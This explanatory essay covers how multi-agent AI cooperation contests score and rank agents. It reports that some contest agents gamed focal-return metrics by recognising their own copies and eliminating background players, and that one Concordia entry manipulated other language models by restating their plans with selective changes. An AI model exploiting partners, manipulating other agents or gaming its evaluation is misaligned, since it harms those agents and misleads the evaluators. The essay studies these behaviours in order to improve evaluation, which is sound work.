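Suppose agents X, Y and Z compete in nine scenarios. They finish in the order X-Y-Z in four scenarios, Y-Z-X in two, and Z-X-Y in three. X beats Y by 7 to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4.

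Copeland's method gives an agent one point for every rival it beats in more scenarios than it loses, and half a point for a tie. Each agent here beats one rival, so all three tie at one point.

Ranked Pairs goes through the same results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. It accepts X's win over Y and Y's win over Z but rejects Z's win over X, so the order is X, Y, Z.

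Lanctot and colleagues developed a rule called *Iterative Maximal Lotteries*. A maximal lottery picks an agent at random, with probabilities chosen so that no single agent or other lottery beats it on average. If one agent beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. In the example, the probabilities are 5/9 for Z, 3/9 for X and 1/9 for Y. The rule then removes every agent with a positive probability, places them on the same level, and repeats the process with the rest. An agent's score combines its level with its probability. Here all three agents share a level, and Z ranks first because it has the highest probability.

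| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | X | Y and Z tied | |
| Copeland | X, Y and Z tied | | |
| Ranked Pairs | X | Y | Z |
| Iterative Maximal Lotteries | Z | X | Y |

Z ranks first under one rule and last under another, even though both rules use the same nine results. Its high probability means only that an unbeatable mixture contains a lot of Z, so an evaluator shouldn't treat small differences within a level as differences in skill.

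The rules agree more often when there is no cycle. If one agent beats every rival head to head, all three voting rules put it first. Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries also resist distortion by copies, unlike Copeland's method. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries because they also guarantee that an agent that wins on two separate sets of scenarios wins when the evaluator combines them. No voting rule without probabilities can guarantee both this and first place for an agent that beats every rival.

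Lanctot and colleagues tested several rules on Diplomacy, a seven-player mixed-motive game of alliances and betrayals. They used each rule to rank people from about 28,000 online games, then checked how well the ranking predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others. Copeland's method made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo. The Borda count, another common voting rule, did significantly worse than Elo, so voting rules don't always improve on it. The test measured how well the rules predict who captures more territory, which is different from how well a player cooperates.

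### How the ranking rule affected Concordia

Smith and colleagues recalculated the Concordia ranking with these voting rules and with an experimental method called Evaluation without Aggregation. That method applies Iterative Maximal Lotteries to individual runs instead of first averaging repeated runs of a scenario. The table gives the positions of the five highest-rated agents and the baseline among all 26 entrants in the evaluation phase. Tied agents are listed in the order Smith and colleagues give.

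| Agent | Elo rating | Elo | Iterative Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

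The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, ranks from 2nd to 13th depending on the method. Smith and colleagues write that it was never among the top five in this phase, but in their tables it is in the top five under three of the five methods. They also describe the top three agents as consistent across methods, although only in2ai_megamind is in the top three under all five.

This variation comes partly from how close the agents were. Ratings of 1588 and 1564 predict that the leader will win 53 per cent of the time. Elo also placed 15 agents above the baseline, but only five did clearly better than it in the statistical comparison.

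Cycles explain some of the rest. Under Iterative Maximal Lotteries, SSCT_super_agent, xaurish_v2v_agent and taehun_cgcal share the level below the leader, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25, so their order means little. Smith and colleagues call fluffy_fluffyagent the sole winner under Evaluation without Aggregation, but in the scores it shares the top level with four other agents and has a probability of about a third.

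The Ranked Pairs column may contain an error. in2ai_megamind has a Copeland score of 25, so it beat all 25 rivals head to head. Ranked Pairs always ranks such an agent alone in first place, but the published column shows it tied with SSCT_super_agent on 23. The column's scores also add up to 325, as Copeland scores for 26 entrants must, so they may be Copeland scores calculated from a different version of the data. Without this column, the winner's positions would still range from 2nd to 13th.

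After the evaluation phase, the organisers ran a cross-play round to decide the contest. Smith and colleagues describe the finalists as the top six in one place and the top five in another, and the tables list the five highest-rated agents and the baseline.

| Agent | Elo in evaluation phase | Elo in cross-play | Position by Elo | Position by all three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 1 | 1 |
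| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 | 2 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 | 3 | 3 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 4 | 5 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 5 | 6 |
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 | 6 | 4 |

The agent that led the evaluation phase finished last by Elo in the later phase, falling from 111 points above a baseline to 26 points below it. Ratings average 1500 in both phases, so a strong agent should lose some points when it plays only other strong agents. But this can't explain why it fell behind the baseline, which faced the same field.

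All three voting rules still place in2ai_megamind above the baseline, and Copeland's method shows that it beat the baseline head to head. Elo can reverse this order because it depends on how heavily an agent wins or loses. Suppose one agent beats the baseline in 55 per cent of comparisons but wins only 20 per cent against each of three others, while the baseline wins 40 per cent against each of those three. Elo rates the baseline higher because it has more wins in total.

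The two agents' designs may explain why the leader changed. The team behind in2ai_megamind wrote that their agent chooses among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. The winner's developer wanted it to find common ground between the other agents while still considering its own expected profit. Skill at countering the organisers' background players might not carry over to stronger partners, but Smith and colleagues didn't test this. In cross-play, the top three were the same under every rule, so the leader's position depended more on the partners than on the rule.

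### Letting the results set the weights

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which treats the evaluation results as a game between two imaginary players and derives the weights from that game. When agents are tested on tasks, one player picks a mixture of agents to get the highest score, and the other picks a mixture of tasks to make that score as low as possible. At equilibrium, the mixture of tasks provides the weights, and each agent's rating is its weighted average score. When agents play each other, both players choose mixtures of agents. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

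Adding a copy of an agent or a task doesn't change the ratings, because the original and the copy split the weight. An evaluator can therefore include every available scenario without worrying that twenty similar ones will dominate the result.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari games. Many programs had appeared better than people on average, but under Nash averaging the human players tied with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited current programs.

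The method still needs normalised scores, as the comparison of A and B shows. With the theoretical bounds, both agents do worse in the first scenario, so the player choosing tasks puts all the weight there, and B wins by 0.50 to 0.40. With the reference agents as bounds, the scenario weights are about 0.29 and 0.71, and A and B tie with a score of 0.71. Under the plain average of normalised scores, A won with the theoretical bounds and B won with the reference agents as bounds.

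Lanctot and colleagues also object that Nash averaging may ignore most of the data, and that a small change in the set of agents can change which data it uses. In their test with eight agents on the 54 Atari games, it gave weight to only four games. When they added a random agent and human scores, it again used four games, but only one was the same. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on the agents supplied, that the method takes control away from the evaluator, and that always looking for the hardest tasks isn't suitable for every purpose.

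The game-based and voting methods are closely related. *Deviation Ratings (2025)* points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, but works with any payoffs in a two-player zero-sum game, whereas maximal lotteries use vote margins. Later researchers extended the idea to games with many players whose interests only partly conflict, as evaluating cooperation requires. *Deviation Ratings* notes that copies can affect the ratings again in those extensions, and proposes a method intended to prevent this.

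### What ranks leave out

Rankings avoid the problem of units by discarding the size of every gain. Returning 3 instead of 2.99 counts as much as returning 3 instead of 0. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that the scores and rewards they ignore may contain useful information. When the aim is to score cooperation, this can hide the main result, because an agent that turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation can move up by one place, the same as an agent that gains a slightly larger share of an existing deal.

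Whom an agent has to beat also matters. If a win means a higher return than another entrant had with the same partners, cooperation can produce wins. In the dilemma example, a cooperator gets 3 per round with a partner that copies, while a constant defector gets 1. But if a win means a higher return than one's partner in the same run, a constant defector never loses, and two agents that cooperate throughout tie. The Diplomacy test counted wins this second way, comparing players within each game.

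A ranking can't show an improvement that all entrants share. Suppose every entrant learns to cooperate and its payoff rises from 1 to 3 per round. The order and the Elo ratings stay the same, because one agent gains Elo points only when another loses them. The average rating could therefore be 1500 at two successive contests whether everyone's payoff stayed the same or tripled.

Normalised returns would show a rise in the whole group's performance, provided the scenarios and bounds stayed the same. A fixed baseline agent in the ranking is less reliable, because more cooperative partners in cross-play would raise the baseline's return too. The gap between it and the other agents could then shrink even as the whole group did better.

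## How scores can reward exploitation

Rescaling and ranking can't correct a score that already favours the wrong agent. Scores based on an agent's own return, and some that count everyone's payoff, can favour an agent that takes from its partners. Others give the highest rating to an agent that lets its partners exploit it.

### Taking a larger share

In the dilemma example, where payoffs run from 0 to 5, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets the highest possible return. On a scale from 0 to 1 it scores 1.0, while an agent that cooperates with the same partner scores 0.6. Defecting lowers the total payoff from 6 to 5 and the partner's payoff from 3 to 0, but neither change affects the defector's score.

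An agent can also raise its score while still cooperating. Suppose a seller can make a product for 1 and a buyer values it at 5. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains add up to 4. At a price of 3, each gains 2. At 4.8, the seller gains 3.8 and the buyer 0.2. If the score is the seller's share of the joint gain, it rises from 0.50 to 0.95, although the joint gain is still 4. Both sales pass the test for mutual gain, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

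Asking for 4.8 is riskier, because the buyer may refuse. But if the buyer would always pay 3, the higher price earns the seller more on average as long as the buyer refuses it less than 47 per cent of the time. Which seller wins a contest therefore depends on how often the background buyers refuse bad offers.

Smith and colleagues label each Concordia substrate with the skills it tests, and they define negotiation as getting the best possible outcome for oneself through communication. They also say that Concordia's fruit merchants must balance profit against long-term relationships, since an overpriced sale today could lose a merchant a later one. That risk only deters a greedy merchant if the co-players remember the price and hold it against him.

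### When exploitation has the highest total

Counting everyone's payoff reduces the reward for exploitation in some games but not all. In the dilemma example, exploitation totals 5 and mutual cooperation totals 6. If defecting against a cooperator gave the defector 7 instead of 5, exploitation would total 7, more than mutual cooperation. Each player would still do better by defecting whatever the other did, and both would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

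The change does break one of Du and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma, because a player with an even chance of exploiting or being exploited now averages 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Two players who take turns exploiting each other would also average 3.5 each, so ranking by the sum correctly places that pattern above constant cooperation. But the sum is also 7 per round when one player always exploits the other.

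Before using the sum, an evaluator can check whether the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs add up to more than the total from mutual cooperation. If they do, the sum will favour exploitation, and the evaluator also needs each player's average over the whole run to distinguish taking turns exploiting each other (3.5 each) from constant exploitation by one player (7 and 0).

### Full marks for the victim

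Joint welfare scoring gives every player in a run the same score, including one who is exploited. In the modified game, a constant cooperator that meets a constant defector gets the maximum score while earning nothing. With the original payoffs, it still scores 0.83, five sixths of the maximum. If it defended itself by defecting too, the total payoff would fall to 2 and its score to 0.33.

Tests with cooperative partners don't reveal this weakness. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the language model Qwen cooperated in all 100 rounds with a fixed partner and earned 300 units, the most of the five models tested. The lowest-scoring model, Phi, earned 177, and 92 people in an earlier experiment averaged 212. An agent that was ready to retaliate but never had reason to would also have earned 300, so an evaluator needs a partner that defects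 to tell the two apart.

Unconditional cooperation can also harm third parties. Tewolde and colleagues describe players that always cooperate as second-order free riders, because they leave others to punish defectors. A defector that does well against such a player has less reason to cooperate with anyone else.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for language models, measured welfare and vulnerability separately. It changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy, which the paper treats as zero-sum because players can form temporary alliances but only one can win. In the modified game, players earn points every winter equal to the supply centres they hold minus the military units they keep, and each tries to maximise their total over a fixed number of years. All seven players can do well by disarming, but a disarmed country is easy to attack.

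Mukobi and colleagues proved that a simplified board has many equilibria, and that all players get more the earlier they disarm. If everyone waits until the last winter to disarm, nobody has time to exploit the others' weakness. Earlier disarmament leaves time for someone to rearm and attack, so rational players can sustain the higher welfare it brings only if the others can punish an attacker together.

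The language models often reached high welfare without that ability. Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model play all seven countries and calculated the Nash welfare, the product of the players' points per year. GPT-4 did best, and many of the other models did no better than a program that made random moves.

The researchers then replaced one or two players with an exploiter. It behaved like GPT-4 until the other countries had disarmed to ten units or fewer, or three years had passed. Then it switched to a program trained to conquer territory in the standard game, and near the end it disarmed again to collect points. The researchers measured exploitability as how many more points the exploiter earned than an ordinary player in the same position.

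Even a single exploiter profited. The models kept disarming beside openly aggressive neighbours and failed to organise a common defence. Mukobi and colleagues call the models "extremely dovish and credulous". The researchers ran each combination of exploiters only once, so the size of the exploiters' gains is uncertain. The models also date from 2023.

Their measure also counts what the exploiter gains rather than what the victims lose. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map than one did, but measured exploitability fell because they had to share the territory and the formula uses the smaller of their two gains.

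The table applies both ideas to long runs of the dilemma example. Welfare is the total payoff per round when the agent plays a copy of itself. Exploitability is the most a partner could gain by behaving differently from a copy.

| Agent | Welfare with a copy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 6 | 2 |
| Starts by cooperating, then copies its partner | 6 | 0 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 |
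| Cooperates with its own copies and defects against everyone else | 6 | 0 |

Using both measures separates the copier from the agent that always cooperates. But the last agent gets the same perfect marks as the copier, although it would exploit any stranger willing to cooperate. Neither measure detects this, because both start from a group of copies. The universalisation mode in Leibo and colleagues' original Melting Pot suite has the same gap. Copies of one agent fill every position, so an agent that cooperates only with its copies passes.

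### The Melting Pot contest of 2023

Several teams in the Melting Pot contest aimed for this kind of agent. The contest attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Each team submitted agents for four substrates:

- **Cleanup** has seven players in this version.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena** has eight players, who collect resources that stand for cooperation or defection. When two of them interact, the resources they carry determine their payoffs.
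- **Allelopathic Harvest** has 16 players, who plant and eat berries. The most common colour of berry ripens faster, but players prefer different colours.
- **Territory: Rooms** has nine players, who start in separate rooms and earn rewards by claiming walls. They can also break through walls and eliminate one another for the rest of the run.

Trivedi and colleagues ran the contest in three stages.

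| Stage | Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Trial | 12 of the held-out scenarios | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out scenarios | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During development, the teams could see the background players' code in the public scenarios. They never saw the code for the held-out scenarios, but for ten days they received scores on 12 of them and could adjust their agents. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the organisers counted the best one. The organisers ranked the teams by focal per-capita return.

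Among the top 12 teams, high focal returns often coincided with poor results for the background players. Trivedi and colleagues found one reason in videos of the runs. In one run of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents eliminated the only background player near them and then shared the territory. Such an attack raises the score because the captured walls earn points and the score leaves out the victim's losses.

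### How the winner recognised its own copies

An agent must identify strangers before it can treat them differently. Agents in the contest could not send each other messages, but they could see what others did. The top-scoring entry, by the team Marlshmallows, used hand-written rules for each substrate instead of a trained model. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how its agents distinguished copies of themselves from background players.

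In Territory: Rooms, the agents began every run with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls. They classed any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence as a background player. Each agent could see only about half of the others at the start, so two agents that met later fired the same beam as a greeting. An agent needed at most eight greetings for its eight fellow players, so anyone who fired more than eight times had to be a background player. From step 70, the agents broke through walls to take unclaimed areas and those held by background players. They also attacked background players within reach, moving just after an opponent had fired, when it couldn't yet fire again.

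In Cleanup, the winner's agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the rest went to pick apples. One cleaner switched to picking apples after seeing two other players in the water, and the other switched after seeing three. If the background players were willing to clean, the winner's agents could leave the cleaning to them and pick apples instead.

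Recognising copies can be useful without harming anyone. Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot so that teams couldn't assign roles in advance, and expected any division of labour to emerge during the run. Lining up at a wall is a sensible way to divide the labour. The harm comes from what agents do once they know who the strangers are.

A group version of the dilemma example shows when focal agents gain by excluding strangers. Four focal agents and one stranger meet in pairs over a long time, with every pair meeting equally often. The table compares focal agents that cooperate with everyone with focal agents that cooperate only with one another. Each cell gives a focal agent's average payoff, then the stranger's.

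| Stranger | Focal agents cooperate with everybody | Focal agents cooperate only with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.00, 3 | 3.50, 0 |
| Copies each partner's last move | 3.00, 3 | 2.50, 1 |
| Always defects | 2.25, 5 | 2.50, 1 |
| **Average** | **2.75, 3.67** | **2.83, 0.67** |

If the three strangers count equally, the exclusive group wins on focal return, although it leaves the average stranger with less than a fifth as much. It does worse only against the stranger that copies.

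Two other leading teams said they wanted such a strategy. The team behind the MeltingTeam entry thought the ideal approach in the prisoner's dilemma arena was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against background players. It found the two too hard to tell apart from images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone because this earned more than defecting against everyone. The team called rookie also wanted cooperation among focal agents and little or none with strangers. In Allelopathic Harvest, it tried to mark its agents by turning them blue, an unpopular colour, but the plan failed because the team mixed up two colour codes.

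The winner did badly in the prisoner's dilemma arena, where its rules did not check for copies. Its agents preferred red resources, which stand for defection. Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight teams and found the winner the weakest in this substrate, though its strong results elsewhere more than made up for that.

### What the organisers concluded

Noise doesn't explain the ranking. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped, and the order held under the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs. The fault was that the organisers chose a measure that leaves out the background players in every run, which a robust average can't correct.

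One of the organisers' three lessons was that agents with hand-written rules overfitted to the focal return more than trained agents did. The organisers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and hadn't allowed for teams writing rules by hand that did.

Training doesn't necessarily protect against the problem. A team called Tess-v1 trained its agents in Territory: Rooms with a reward of 1 for eliminating another player and 0.75 for claiming a wall. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team also rewarded them for eliminating players that planted any colour except red. Teams that train their agents choose the training rewards, and a contest that counts only focal returns gives them a reason to reward aggression.

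Averaging scores across substrates also let the top two teams win despite very poor results in some substrates. Trivedi and colleagues suspected that the final scenarios had been too similar to the public ones.

Finally, they concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour, but that depends on the measures. When two agents eliminate a neighbour and claim all its walls, the total return of all players (the utilitarian sum) may hardly change, so adding it to the score might not have lowered the agents' rank. The lowest individual return would show the damage, as long as the evaluator included the background players.

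### Manipulation and favouritism in Concordia

Concordia's organisers restricted their contest to settings meant to reward mutual gain, but some participants still prepared for conflict. The developers of the entry peace_agent told Smith and colleagues that it used an "adversarial strategy". It repeated its opponents' stated plans with selective changes to manipulate their reasoning. The developers were exploiting how easily language models are influenced by what they have just read. They also described the contest as a zero-sum environment, the opposite of what the organisers intended. The published rankings don't list peace_agent by name, so they don't show whether the strategy worked.

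Recognising copies didn't lead to a high rank in this contest. An entry called Sherlock changed its strategy when it detected other Sherlock agents, and another, Secret AIgent, tried to detect clones so that it could cooperate with them. By Elo rating, Sherlock finished 23rd of 26 and Secret AIgent 20th, both behind the organisers' simple baseline. Two entries are only weak evidence that favouring copies doesn't help, especially since both agents had many other features and ran on a small language model.

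Language models may also favour similar partners without any special code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead them to cooperate. In one version of the experiment, two models took the same benchmark test and were then told what percentage of their decision-making matched, based on their answers. A model that cooperates with its copies may therefore cooperate less with a partner it believes is different.

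### Adding the partners' returns

The simplest remedy is to report how the partners fared. Two years before the contest, Leibo and colleagues suggested measuring the background players' average return, and the inequality among them, as secondary measures, because harm to these players might indicate harm to people if someone deployed the agents. Agapiou and colleagues repeated the suggestion in 2022 but warned that many other reasonable-sounding metrics don't work well across the whole suite. After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues again recommended studying the background players' returns.

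In the group example, this measure identifies the exclusive agents, because strangers average 0.67 with them instead of 3.67. But it also penalises self-defence, because the stranger that always defects gets 5 from agents that give in and only 1 from agents that resist. Melting Pot includes scenarios like this. In one, an aggressor enters the focal agents' territory, and a low return for the aggressor is a success. An evaluator should therefore report the returns of cooperative and hostile partners separately.

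Combining the two returns into one number causes another problem. Suppose an agent's score is its own return plus a weight times its partner's return. In the dilemma example, any weight above two thirds puts mutual cooperation ahead of exploitation. In the sale, no weight favors the middle price of 3. If the weight is below 1, the seller scores highest by charging 5. If it is above 1, the seller scores highest by charging 1, which gives the buyer the whole gain. At exactly 1, every price scores the same. Reporting the two returns separately avoids this but leaves the evaluator without a single number to rank by.

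### Requiring that no partner loses

An evaluator could instead disqualify any result that leaves a partner below its baseline. With mutual defection as the baseline, this rules out one-sided exploitation in the dilemma example but not the sale at 4.8.

The same rule allows a strategy that game theorists call extortion. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed linear relationship between both players' average payoffs. The player needs to remember only the previous round. In the dilemma example, an extortioner could use these rules:

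- After both cooperated, cooperate with probability 11/13.
- After cooperating while the partner defected, cooperate with probability 1/2.
- After defecting while the partner cooperated, cooperate with probability 7/26.
- After both defected, defect.

Over a long run, the extortioner's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then three times its partner's, whatever the partner does. Any increase in the partner's payoff therefore raises the extortioner's by three times as much. The partner does best by always cooperating, in which case both players cooperate in 7 of every 11 rounds on average and the extortioner defects in the other 4. The extortioner averages 3.73 and the partner 1.91. Both exceed the baseline of 1, so the result counts as a mutual gain, and the extortioner earns more than the 3 it would get if it also always cooperated.

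People sometimes give in to this strategy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs using either extortionate or generous strategies of this type. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and the players knew that their opponent was a computer. After some learning, these players cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Knowing that the opponent was a program may have mattered, since refusing to cooperate can't shame or anger a computer into offering better terms.

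Extortion is difficult to identify from a record of play because its strict definition depends on the exact probabilities in a player's strategy. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for detecting it. Such a method could supplement a comparison of returns, which shows that one player gained more but not how. Open-ended games would still need an equivalent method, because their moves aren't simply cooperation or defection.

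### Using several welfare measures

The lowest payoff can reveal poor outcomes for one agent that the no-loss rule allows. In the sale, the lowest payoff is 2 at a price of 3 but only 0.2 at a price of 4.8. The table compares the measures for four outcomes in the dilemma example, with the focal agent's payoff listed first.

| Result | Payoffs | Partner at or above baseline? | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
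| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | Yes | 6 | 3 |
| Agent exploits a cooperator | 5, 0 | No | 5 | 0 |
| Agent extorts its partner | 3.73, 1.91 | Yes | 5.64 | 1.91 |
| Partner exploits the agent | 0, 5 | Yes | 5 | 0 |

Only the minimum clearly separates mutual cooperation from the other three. Extortion lowers the sum by 6 per cent but the minimum by more than a third. However, both welfare measures give the exploiter and the victim the same score. The inequity indicator in M3-Bench does too, because Xie and colleagues divide the absolute gap between the two payoffs by the range of possible rewards. An evaluator needs to keep the sign of the gap to see who benefited.

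M3-Bench's exploitation rate does show who defected against whom. But it doesn't apply to the overpriced sale, where the seller never defects, and it counts every defection equally, no matter how much the partner loses.

### Including partners that retaliate

If partners retaliate, exploitation can lower an agent's own return, and the evaluator can keep the original score. In the group example, the exclusive agents lose half a point when the stranger copies its partners' moves. They still win overall if the share of constant cooperators among the strangers, plus half the share of constant defectors, exceeds the share of copiers. If half the strangers were copiers, a quarter constant cooperators and a quarter constant defectors, the agents that cooperate with everybody would win.

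The Melting Pot contest already included retaliation. Some background players in the prisoner's dilemma arena cooperated until someone had defected against them once, twice or three times, and then defected in all later interactions. Their retaliation may have contributed to the winner's poor result there. But the team called rookie took these players as a reason to defect. A player that tolerates two defections also lets an agent exploit it twice without retaliation. With the payoffs of the dilemma example, each of those defections would raise the agent's payoff by 2 and lower the partner's by 3.

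Agents can also exploit a partner's willingness to reciprocate. In one Cleanup scenario, the background players cleaned the river once a focal agent had started. According to *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, focal agents lined up to identify one another, prompted the background players to clean, and then switched to eating apples. The organisers didn't consider this necessarily antisocial, but it left the background players doing the cleaning, which earns no reward.

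Adding more retaliators doesn't deter an agent that tests each partner and then plays whatever gives it the highest return. It exploits only the constant cooperators, and its return is at least as high as that of either group in the table, whatever the mix. Removing the constant cooperators from the test would hide this behaviour instead of preventing it. The evaluator should keep them and score the scenarios that include them by the cooperators' returns, since a high return for the focal agent may only mean that it found someone to exploit.

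## Telling cooperation apart from luck

An agent can earn a high score without exploiting anyone and still not deserve it. In Concordia's Pub Coordination, friends who carefully agree on a pub may find it closed, while friends who never discussed it may all turn up at one that is open. Undeserved scores have four main sources:

- **Random events** in the game can favour an agent, as when the pub it chose stays open.
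- **Accidental coordination** occurs when players' choices match although nobody tried to match anyone.
- **Generous partners** give an agent a good result whatever it does.
- **Easy scenarios** don't require any cooperation.

Extra runs average out random events. They don't remove the other three, which recur however often the evaluator repeats the scenario.

### Matching by chance

Two people who each toss a coin to choose between Bach and Stravinsky end up at the same concert half the time. If two agents match in 75 per cent of runs, only the part above 50 per cent is evidence of coordination. The usual correction is

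(observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

which gives (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Coin tossers score 0 on average, and a pair that always matches scores 1. With ten concerts to choose from, the chance rate falls to 0.1, and the same 75 per cent becomes 0.72.

The right chance rate isn't always obvious. Suppose both agents like Bach and choose it 80 per cent of the time without considering each other. They match in 68 per cent of runs, which scores 0.36 if the chance rate is set at 50 per cent, the rate for two coin tossers. If the evaluator instead calculates the chance rate from how often each agent chooses each option, as Cohen's kappa does, the score is 0. But that method gives no credit for a settled convention. If both agents always choose Bach, the expected match rate is 1 and the score is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

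A better comparison is with what the same agents choose when they have no reason to match.

### The coordination index

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, report results that allow this comparison. They measured agreement in a group with the Coordination Index, which is the probability that two randomly picked members chose the same option:

CI = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

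Here nⱼ is the number of players who chose option j, and n is the number of players. Multiplying by the number of options, m, gives the Normalised Coordination Index:

NCI = m · CI

Random choice gives an NCI of 1 on average, and perfect agreement gives m, the number of options. Suppose ten people choose among five evenings, with six picking Saturday and one picking each of the others. The CI is 30/90 = 0.33 and the NCI is 1.67. The formula (NCI − 1)/(m − 1) rescales the NCI so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, which gives 0.17 here. An NCI of 1.5 is halfway from chance to perfect agreement with two options but only an eighth of the way with five, so averaging NCIs over questions with different numbers of options can mislead.

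Aharon and colleagues gave language models 28 questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. Each question had three versions:

- **Pick:** choose any option, with no partner involved.
- **Guess:** guess what a partner will choose.
- **Coordinate:** choose the same option as a partner, or neither earns anything.

The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The table shows the average NCI for people and for two families of open models, Llama and Qwen.

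| City and group | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Rise from pick to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Amsterdam: Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Amsterdam: Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 0.15 |
| Nottingham: people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 0.98 |
| Nottingham: Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 | 0.29 |
| Nottingham: Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 0.15 |

The "pick" column suggests that the language models agreed mostly because they had similar habits, although Aharon and colleagues conclude that they are remarkably good at coordinating without communication. In Nottingham, the Llama models showed about four fifths of their above-chance agreement when they had no partner. People showed only about a sixth of theirs without a partner, because they changed their answers when they needed to match someone.

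Similar habits help when an agent interacts with related agents, but they may not help with unrelated ones. In Aharon and colleagues' study of a mixed set of seven models, people clearly outperformed the models on the Nottingham "guess" and "coordinate" questions.

A group's index also doesn't measure how well its members would match anyone outside it. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who tried to coordinate chose Florida. Models told to choose the most distinctive option favoured Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The two groups had almost the same NCI, 2.88 for people and 2.86 for the models, yet a person paired with one of these models would often have failed to match it. To estimate how often such pairs would match, an evaluator can multiply the share of people who chose each option by the share of models that chose it, then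 add up the results.

Instructions can raise the index without making an agent better at adjusting to a partner. When the prompt told the models to choose as a person from Nottingham would, their "coordinate" scores rose to 2.66 for Llama and 2.31 for Qwen, above the human 2.18. But their "pick" scores also rose, to 2.48 for Llama and 2.47 for Qwen, so Qwen's answers agreed more when it had no partner than when it did. More step-by-step reasoning didn't help either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option, which is a poor rule when the order changes from run to run.

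The Llama and Qwen models in the table date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison between "pick" and "coordinate" works for any agent.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Random events average out slowly. Suppose two agents' true average scores differ by 0.05, and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3. The number of runs needed per agent is about

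2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.3² / 0.05² = 565

The 1.96 keeps the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. These are the usual standards. Detecting a difference half as large, 0.025, would take four times as many runs.

The Melting Pot contest used 4, 20 and 80 runs per scenario. With the same standard deviation, 4 runs would reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.59 in one scenario, 20 runs about 0.27, and 80 runs about 0.13. Pooling all 51 final scenarios gives 4,080 runs per agent, enough to detect an average difference of about 0.02.

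That precision applies only to those 51 scenarios. An evaluator who wants to know which agent would do better in new scenarios has a sample of 51, no matter how many times each scenario is run. If the gap between two agents varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average gap has to be about 0.12 before the evaluator can detect it with 51 scenarios, and about 0.22 with Concordia's 14 held-out scenarios.

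Testing two agents on the same random seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. A seed is the starting number from which a program generates its random events, so agents that share a seed can face the same pub closures. If r is the correlation between their scores on the same seeds, the number of runs per agent falls from 565 to 565 · (1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 leaves about 283 runs, and 0.8 leaves 113. The benefit shrinks in long games, because once the agents act differently, the same random numbers may produce different events.

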